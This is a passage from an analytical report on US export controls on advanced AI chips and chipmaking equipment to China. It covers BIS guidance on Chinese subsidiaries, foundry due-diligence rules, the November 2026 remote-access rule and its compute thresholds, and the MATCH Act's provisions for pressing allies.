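Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that administration officials spent the following week disputing whether their own policy had left a gap. If the licence requirement had stayed in force, every unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary between May 2025 and May 2026 was a violation for which BIS could penalise the seller. If it had lapsed, those sales were lawful, and the government had itself opened a loophole for Nvidia's best chips.

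BIS therefore had a strong reason to deny that a gap had existed, because an admission would have embarrassed the agency and weakened any case against a seller. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) still treated the guidance as an admission. It said that American companies appeared to have sold chips "illicitly", but also that BIS had produced a loophole. Those descriptions conflict, because a sale through a loophole is legal. The guidance admits neither illicit sales nor a loophole, and says only that the requirement continued and directs readers to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

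BIS's reading fits the history of the rule, but a company that BIS charged over a sale made in 2025 could argue that the agency's silence that year left it without fair warning. Crowell & Moring wrote in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) that the guidance addressed confusion in the industry.

There is no reliable count of the chips involved. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands from one unnamed source quoted in the South China Morning Post. FDD points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but many companies without Chinese parents were building data centres there too.

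The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". FDD wanted BIS to start taking unlawfully bought chips away from Chinese companies, and criticised the agency for not requiring chipmakers to check that their orders were not going to Chinese subsidiaries. The guidance specified which sales needed a licence, but gave BIS no new way to find sales made without one.

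### Ordering chips through a front company

Huawei cannot openly order advanced chips from TSMC, because the 2020 foreign direct product rule bars TSMC from making them for Huawei. But a front company can submit Huawei's design as its own and lie about what the chips are for. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, makes dies from a design that the customer sends as a data file. The foundry can tell from the file how large and complex the design is, but not which company will use the finished chips.

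Bare dies are also hard to classify because a packaging company may later combine several of them or add high-bandwidth memory, so the finished product can be much more powerful than a single die.

Huawei obtained millions of logic dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP. If Sophgo hid Huawei's role, the purchases were evasion rather than use of a loophole. The rules were weak because they let a foundry rely too heavily on what its customer told it.

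BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre chip. Unless they can overcome that presumption, they need a licence wherever a restricted chip would require one, and they can refuse an order without proving that the customer is lying.

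One way to do that is for the designer to be on BIS's approved list or have a similar "authorized" status. Another is for the foundry or an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit leaves room for ordinary products such as high-end phone processors, which have about 20 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule a day after the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two as working in tandem, and BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule put the foundry rule in doubt. The foundry rule's presumption only establishes what kind of chip is being shipped, and the foundry needs a licence only if another provision requires one for that kind of chip and that destination. For many countries, that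 provision was the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. Without it, a foundry could argue that it was free to send advanced dies to an unapproved designer in a country such as Singapore, even if it presumed that they were AI chips.

As soon as the May 2026 guidance came out, McGuire said that BIS had not made clear whether it was enforcing the foundry checks. In August Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, wrote to Kessler, the head of BIS, asking the agency to confirm that the rule was in effect. Moolenaar said many companies already appeared to be following the stricter reading. He worried that others might adopt the looser one, or use it as a defence if BIS prosecuted them.

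The letter proposed that BIS either publish short guidance like that of 31 May or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries' exports. BIS repealed the rule in November, about fourteen weeks after the committee publicised the letter. It also narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries for which AI chips require a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the location of the designer's ultimate parent can also matter.

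The letter may not have caused these changes, because officials were already working on the November rule in August. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule does not mention the separate worldwide requirement that Moolenaar suggested. A front company may therefore still have an advantage if it hides its Chinese owner and operates from a country where AI chips need no licence.

### Why renting chips was not an export

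A Chinese AI company can also rent chips from a data centre in Malaysia or Japan. It uploads its training data, runs the job over the internet and downloads the trained model, while the chips stay in the data centre.

Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technology move to another country or person. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore buy restricted chips lawfully and rent them to a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to buy them.

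*Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data-centre services company Introl, gives two examples of remote access. The Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent gained access to 15,000 through Datasection, a Japanese provider, under contracts worth $1.2 billion.

In the October 2023 rule that brought the A800 under export controls, BIS expressed concern that China could use rented computing power to undermine the controls, and asked the public how it should respond. The rule restricting the practice took effect 37 months later.

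BIS took a smaller step in January 2026 by setting conditions for licences to sell H200-class chips. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires applicants to list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The company receiving the chips must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The conditions cover only sales under these licences, so they do not affect most foreign data centres.

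In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, telling Congress that existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl. The Senate was considering other chip bills, some alongside the MATCH Act. By August the administration was drafting its own rule, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

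### What the November 2026 rule requires

The interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Because the rule uses BIS's existing power over the chips and does not classify renting as an export, BIS could keep much of its 2009 position. Lawler's bill would go further by treating some remote access as an export.

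The control also applies if the use changes later. If a Japanese data centre buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even though the original sale was lawful. A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, not under a presumption of denial.

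"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP added together. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 B200s would reach the threshold. At that score, the INF Tech arrangement would be about seven times the threshold and Tencent's about 45 times. Operators must count "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share work and data as one system.

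The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same security threat.

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. It says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

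The table shows the effect on buyers of H200 chips outside the United States. It assumes that the buyer does not use the recommender exemption and that its data centres are not linked to others.

| Buyer and use | Licence needed before? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for its own use | Yes, according to BIS | Yes |
| Japanese data centre in Japan, renting 1,000 chips to a Chinese company | No | Yes |
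| The same data centre, renting 500 chips to that company | No | No |
| Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia, serving only local customers | No | Yes |
| American company's data centre in Malaysia, serving only local customers | No | No, if the exporter files the reports |

A Chinese company can still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same processing power as the H100 and H200. On 760 chips running continuously, that would take:

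2,800,000 ÷ (760 × 24) ≈ 153 days

A cluster just inside the limit could therefore repeat that training run in about five months. V3 is now an old model, and the figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments. The most advanced models of late 2026 need far more computing power, so the limit should still make it hard to train one in a single rented data centre. However, a Chinese company might rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators.

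The control also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States. A chip sold to an American data centre for use there is not exported, so the new requirement does not apply to the sale. A Chinese company that rents that chip is using American technology remotely, just as it would be if the chip were in Malaysia.

### Criticisms and enforcement

To comply with the rule, a data centre operator has to know who ultimately owns each large customer and whether the customer's use has changed, but a front company that could deceive TSMC could also deceive the operator. The Institute for Security and Technology describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power. Use is harder to police than shipments, because an exporter can check a shipment once, while a data centre operator may take new customers every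 day.

The recommender exemption adds to the difficulty because a company can use the same chips to recommend videos one week and train a language model the next. To tell the difference, the operator would need to know enough about the customer's work, which many customers want to keep private.

BIS can still pressure foreign operators because they need its permission for future chips. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations. These threats could work well against a large data-centre company that plans to keep expanding, but are weaker against a shell company that only needs to operate until it has trained one model.

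Critics also questioned how the administration had made the rule. BIS (2026) said in its press release that officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen anyone outside BIS write one of its rules. BIS officials still have to interpret the rule, decide on applications and investigate violations.

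The unusual arrangement followed a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would violate export controls, but renting out chips in Southeast Asia was generally lawful before November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

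The dispute probably influenced the timing of the rule. BIS released it on 16 November, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. But the administration had already been drafting a rule for months, so the scandal cannot have been the original reason for it. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

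The rules will also burden companies that have no Chinese customers. A Malaysian data centre must now apply for a licence to buy chips that a nearby American competitor can receive without one. Singapore said it was studying the details, and Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom.

Past sales may cause legal disputes here too. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. If BIS treats some of that business as illegal, operators can cite the opinions BIS issued in 2009 and 2014. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the main subjects will probably include the threshold and the method of adding data centres together.

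## The MATCH Act: closing the gaps by law and pressing allies to follow

The MATCH Act would require the US government to restrict more sales of chipmaking tools to China and would give allied governments a deadline to do the same. If an ally missed the deadline, BIS would have to apply US controls to that country's companies. Members of the House and Senate introduced the bill in April 2026. As of 8 December, a version was in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

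BIS could already do most of what the bill requires by changing its own regulations, but it has not made those changes, so the sponsors want a law. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, observed that the agency had updated its chip controls every year from October 2022 but not substantively since December 2024.

### Tools and companies in the March draft

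The broadest known version of the MATCH Act is the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dated 27 March 2026. It would give BIS and the State Department 60 days to list the tools that need country-wide controls. A tool or component would qualify if no "country of concern" (a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) made it in high volume and to the standard of the world's leading supplier. The test would leave out tools that China already makes at that volume and standard, since banning those would cost foreign companies sales without denying China anything.

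The drafters also set a minimum list, so that the agencies could not leave out the most important tools:

- everything that already needs a licence for any buyer in a country of concern
- all immersion DUV lithography machines
- cryogenic etching tools, which cool the wafer far below freezing to cut deep, narrow holes, mainly for memory chips
- tools that etch and fill the vertical connections between stacked chips
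- tools that deposit cobalt, a metal used in very fine wiring
- tools and components in ECCNs 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, unless the agencies decided that a particular item did not qualify

The draft covers immersion machines regardless of their overlay, so it would end the distinction that lets some Chinese fabs buy ASML's NXT:1980i for older chips. Including 3B993 would affect American and Japanese companies even more widely, because that entry contains many etching and deposition tools that work on both older and advanced lines.

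The Act would apply stricter rules to "covered facilities". These include any fab making advanced chips in a country of concern, and any facility belonging to a Chinese toolmaker or to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or the chipmaking group Hua Hong. Suppliers could not send these facilities anything the United States can regulate, from lithography machines to vacuum pumps. SMIC would lose foreign suppliers for its 28-nanometre fabs as well as its 7-nanometre ones, and CXMT would lose its foreign suppliers too, even though it is not on the Entity List.

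The draft goes much further than the suspended Affiliates Rule, which depends on 50% ownership. It covers any facility that one of these companies has ever owned or controlled, and any business that has a joint venture or joint research agreement with one of them. Read literally, it could cover a foreign chipmaker's own fab because the chipmaker was developing a tool with Naura, though the sponsors probably did not intend that.

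They did protect the fabs that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC already run in China. The country-wide controls would not apply to exports to an existing fab that remained in the hands of a company based outside the countries of concern, but new fabs would not be exempt.

### Parts and servicing

The March draft would close most of the sub-system gap. A component that China could not match would need a licence for any buyer there. All other parts would still need a licence if going to a Chinese toolmaker, because toolmakers are covered facilities.

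A listed Chinese toolmaker can buy the Japanese power generator without a licence. Under the draft, the United States could regulate the generator even if a Japanese company designed and built it in Japan, because its control circuits contain chips and the draft presumes that every chip was made with American technology or equipment. If Japan did not refuse the sale under its own rules by the deadline, BIS would have to prohibit it. This would apply even if the generator was not "specially designed" for an advanced tool and manufacturers also used it for coating glass.

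Parts with no chip in them, such as a ceramic wafer chuck, would remain harder to cover.

The MATCH Act defines servicing broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and maintenance advice. Any company would need a licence to do this work on foreign tools in a covered facility, and the government's policy would be to refuse. ASML could not avoid the restriction by keeping its engineers out of China and guiding a fab's staff by video.

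### The allied deadline and American parts

American diplomats would have to start negotiating as soon as the bill became law. They would ask each country that makes the listed tools to adopt country-wide controls on them and to stop supplying and servicing the covered facilities. Under the March draft, BIS and the State Department would have to tell Congress after 150 days whether all of those countries had done so.

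If a country had not matched US controls, BIS would have to issue rules applying country-wide controls to its tools and components, prohibiting its companies from supplying covered facilities, and requiring licences for servicing at those facilities. BIS could drop the controls on a country's exports once its government had matched them, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the government had weakened its own rules.

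The draft gives BIS two ways to regulate a foreign tool. The direct way is to declare the whole tool subject to US law, which BIS could do if the tool contains any controlled US content, if its maker used American technology or equipment, or if it contains a chip presumed to have an American link. BIS used similar tests in December 2024 but exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act would make that exemption depend on what each government actually restricted.

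The indirect way is to control the American parts before they go into the tool. The light sources that Cymer, ASML's Californian subsidiary, makes for DUV machines are already subject to the EAR. BIS could require a licence for any light source going into a machine for China. Without one, ASML would have to build the machine without Cymer's part or give up the sale. If it used the part anyway, it would risk losing light sources for its other customers' machines. This measure might be easier to defend because BIS would not have to claim that US law covers the finished Dutch machine.

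This gives Washington the most power over parts that only American companies can make. Cymer has a Japanese competitor, Gigaphoton, so Japan's cooperation would matter even for a control aimed at a Dutch machine.

### What changed between March and June

Lawmakers had already narrowed the bill before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it. Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld wrote in April that they had removed many restrictions from the early April version, including the country-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. The revised bill still barred foreign companies from supplying Chinese chipmakers such as CXMT and YMTC.

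Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* attributed the change to industry pressure. It called the removal somewhat cosmetic, because existing controls already stopped Chinese chipmakers from getting cryogenic etching tools. If so, the toolmakers gained little in immediate sales, but they avoided a statutory ban on a whole type of tool, which BIS could not have relaxed as the technology aged.

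In June, Michael Baumgartner, the Washington Republican who sponsors the bill in the House, offered a further revision as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares this revision with the March draft.

| Subject | March draft | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
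| Tools controlled for all of China | All immersion DUV, cryogenic etching, stacked-chip connection and cobalt tools; 3B001 and 3B002; usually 3B993 | 3B001 and 3B002; from 3B993, only certain lithography machines |
| Named chipmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and many of their partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if US controls on buyers or uses restricted them on 1 January 2026 |
| Chinese toolmakers | All | All |
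| Decisions on export licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |

The March draft gave allies up to 240 days, including the extension. The June amendment makes 240 days the ordinary deadline and allows an extension to 300. Chinese fabs could keep buying tools throughout, and both versions acknowledge that the fabs might use a delay to stockpile them.

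The June amendment also gives BIS more freedom over licences. It replaces a policy of denial, under which the agency would be expected to refuse every application, with a presumption of denial, which lets an applicant argue that its sale is an exception. The rule on servicing is looser still, and its wording is unclear. The agencies would have to certify that US and allied officials review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports or just a common standard for every country.

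The amendment removes most of the tools in 3B993 from the minimum list. The agencies could still add them after a review, but would no longer presume that they belong there. The amendment keeps the lithography machines on the list and sets aside one of the technical limits in their entry, apparently the one for overlay, so it should still cover the immersion machines that Chinese fabs buy most. A cryogenic etching tool would also remain controlled if it met the description in 3B001 or 3B002.

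The bill no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, and it now omits the clause on joint ventures and research partners. It would still cover a fab that worked with Huawei if the fab made advanced chips, but officials would have to establish that it made them. The current end-use controls are hard to enforce for the same reason.

The June amendment is more specific about sub-systems, however. The White House's AI Action Plan named none. The amendment would have the agencies assess electrostatic wafer chucks, DUV light sources, lasers, optics, some radio-frequency power generators and the matching networks that connect a generator to its plasma chamber. To leave any of these off the list, the agencies would have to explain why and certify that the government had no information suggesting that it belonged there. Chinese toolmakers also remain restricted buyers, so the amendment would still cut them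 off from most foreign parts, subject to licences.

The amendment has one provision that BIS could use to justify doing less. It would not direct the government to adopt "unilateral controls" that allied rules do not match in practice. American toolmakers have an interest in this clause because they have already lost sales to competitors under weaker allied rules. But BIS could argue that it need not tighten American controls at all if it doubted that it could make a Dutch or Japanese company comply. That reading would conflict with other parts of the amendment, which require new American controls after 240 days whatever the allies do.

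### From the April vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Brian Mast said that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to "for years to come". That overstates the bill's likely effect, because Chinese fabs already have several hundred immersion machines. The Select Committee on the CCP had recommended passing the MATCH Act in a report the week before, according to its *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

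The committee considered more than 20 export control bills that day. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment* called the session the largest of its kind in the history of Congress and reported that China's commerce ministry had warned the legislation would "severely disrupt" chip supply chains.

Few bills of this kind get a separate vote in both chambers, so supporters tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set military policy. A president who dislikes one provision must still sign or veto the whole bill. A newsletter republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) reported that by mid-July the MATCH Act was in a package of changes to the Senate's version, along with two bills on AI chips, and that all three faced significant opposition across the tech industry. Beijing denounced the move that week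 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version because of its cost and the war in Iran. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

In late August the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action urged House leaders to keep the chip bills in the final text. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills. They would have required new sub-system controls, which the administration itself had called for in July 2025.

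Support grew in the autumn. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A Reuters report, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), linked the momentum to revelations about Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed. That scandal concerned AI chips, not etching or lithography machines, so the MATCH Act seems to have gained from being in the same package as the chip bills.

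Reports from 8 December appear to conflict on whether the MATCH Act stayed in the defence bill. That morning the Dutch technology site IO+ relayed a warning from Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, that the act was too broad and might slip to the following year if lawmakers could not amend it in time (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). Later that day a senior House Republican released the text negotiated for both chambers, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld reported that this text included the MATCH Act and that the House could vote on it that week.

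According to the later report, the MATCH Act was in the defence bill as of the evening of 8 December, but it was not law. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and President Trump had to sign it.

McGuire told Reuters that lawmakers had softened this version too, but that it would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that China can now buy. That suggests the central mechanism survived, but it does not show how long allies would have or what would happen to servicing and sub-systems. The June amendment is the best detailed guide on those points, though the final terms may be weaker.

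### The case for compelling allies

Supporters argue that the United States has spent long enough trying to persuade its allies. It has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022. Both have adopted country-wide controls on the most advanced tools, but neither has matched the American limits on selling to restricted fabs, supplying Chinese toolmakers or servicing installed machines. The conservative groups wrote in their letter to House leaders that China was "actively" exploiting gaps in the controls on manufacturing equipment, according to American Compass.

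Two earlier episodes help test the argument. In 2023, the United States claimed control over some sales of older ASML immersion models, and within a year the Dutch government put those models under its own licensing. In December 2024, BIS instead exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its new rules, and ten months later neither country had matched the American restrictions.

The comparison favours the bill's supporters, though two cases cannot prove much. The Dutch government may have taken over the licensing mainly to keep control of its own exports, and it kept approving sales to some older-chip fabs. Pressure led to a Dutch licence requirement, which is less than the near-total ban the MATCH Act seeks.

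Supporters also say that the bill would treat American companies more fairly, because matching rules would stop foreign competitors from taking orders that American companies have to refuse. The June amendment forbids the Commerce Secretary to use the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over companies in allied countries. Dutch and Japanese officials could reasonably see that clause as evidence that the bill is partly about commerce.

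### Objections from Europe and from toolmakers

The Dutch government's main objection is that it should decide what Dutch companies may export. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the government also cited economic risks. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, promised to do everything in their power to stop the bill, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on each other.

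Supporters can answer that the bill begins with negotiations and lets each government write its own rules. A country that adopted equivalent controls would keep its own licensing system, and BIS could lift the American controls on its exports. This answers only part of the objection, because Washington would set the deadline and decide which controls counted as equivalent. The Netherlands could choose only how to carry out the policy.

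ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That figure is better treated as a ceiling than a forecast, because under the June amendment ASML could still sell less advanced, non-immersion machines to Chinese fabs that were not on the restricted list, and could apply for licences to service the rest. Some of the lost sales might also move to fabs in other countries, though probably not at once.

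ASML's warning that others would take over its machines in China also applies to the bill, since both versions restrict servicing. Japanese toolmakers, including Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron, could lose sales too. Suppliers such as Zeiss, the German company that makes the lenses and mirrors for ASML's machines, could also lose sales because the June amendment includes optics among the components for review.

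A longer-term danger is that foreign toolmakers would respond by removing American parts from their products. The present 25% de minimis threshold rewards small changes. In the earlier example of a $10 million tool with $2.6 million of controlled US parts, the toolmaker could escape the rule by replacing just $100,000 of them. The MATCH Act uses a 0% threshold, so the company would have to replace all $2.6 million:

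$2.6 million ÷ $100,000 = 26 times as much

Even then, the tool would probably contain a chip made with American equipment, so supporters have a good argument that no toolmaker could escape the controls quickly. Replacing a few American parts would not help a toolmaker under the direct method of control, and the bill might even reduce the incentive to replace them.

The danger is greater over ten years than over two. If any American part were enough to bring a tool under US control, companies that wanted to keep selling to China would have a reason to avoid American parts, and European and Japanese governments would have a reason to fund alternatives. Chips would be the hardest part to replace, because nearly every chip factory in the world uses American tools. Light sources, generators and gas-delivery units would be easier. American component makers could lose business in Europe and Japan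 long before any foreign toolmaker escaped US jurisdiction.

China could also retaliate against the allies, whose manufacturers depend on its rare earths as American ones do. An ally that adopted the controls itself would be choosing to take that risk, so some governments may let the deadline pass and leave BIS to impose the controls, which would at least allow them to tell Beijing that they had refused. The bill contains no money or guaranteed supply of materials for countries that suffer retaliation, although the June amendment would require officials to report on what additional incentives allies might need.

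### What a law would change

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the clearest argument for putting controls into statute. BIS suspended it within weeks, without asking Congress. If the requirement had been in a statute, the administration would have needed a new law to suspend it, unless the statute already gave it that power.

The June amendment would let the Commerce Secretary extend the deadline only once, by up to 60 days, and only by certifying that the extension served national security and that an allied government was taking concrete steps to adopt the controls. A promise from China to sell more rare earths would not meet those conditions. The minimum list of tools also refers to the control list as it stood on 1 January 2026, so BIS could not shorten the minimum list by editing the control list.

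This would matter in negotiations with the allies as well as with China. A Dutch minister who expects Washington to trade away a threatened control has good reason to wait, and a deadline in law is more believable than such a threat. It would also limit American diplomats, who could not offer a reluctant government another year in exchange for part of what they wanted.

For the same reason, critics can say that a statute would remove a useful bargaining tool. The administration gave up the Affiliates Rule to get relief from Chinese controls on metals that American factories needed. It could not make such a trade with controls that only Congress could lift, and China might respond to a permanent restriction by imposing its own. Lawfare, a legal publication, identified the same tension between Congress and the president over control of export policy in the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the two chip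 bills in the defence package. Supporters of the MATCH Act would reply that a security control is much less useful if China can bargain for its removal.

The administration could still soften the law in several ways. It could approve more licences, since a presumption of denial allows exceptions. It could certify that a weak allied system has "the same practical effect" as the American one, and under the June amendment it could give Congress that certification in confidence. It could also decline to control tools outside the minimum list by finding that China already makes comparable ones.

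BIS could also miss the deadline. Both versions apply a section of the 2018 export control law that exempts the agency's decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company or campaign group would struggle to get a judge to order BIS to act. Congress would have to rely on hearings, budgets and delays to nominations. Both versions would also expire after five years, and Chinese companies could plan for that date.
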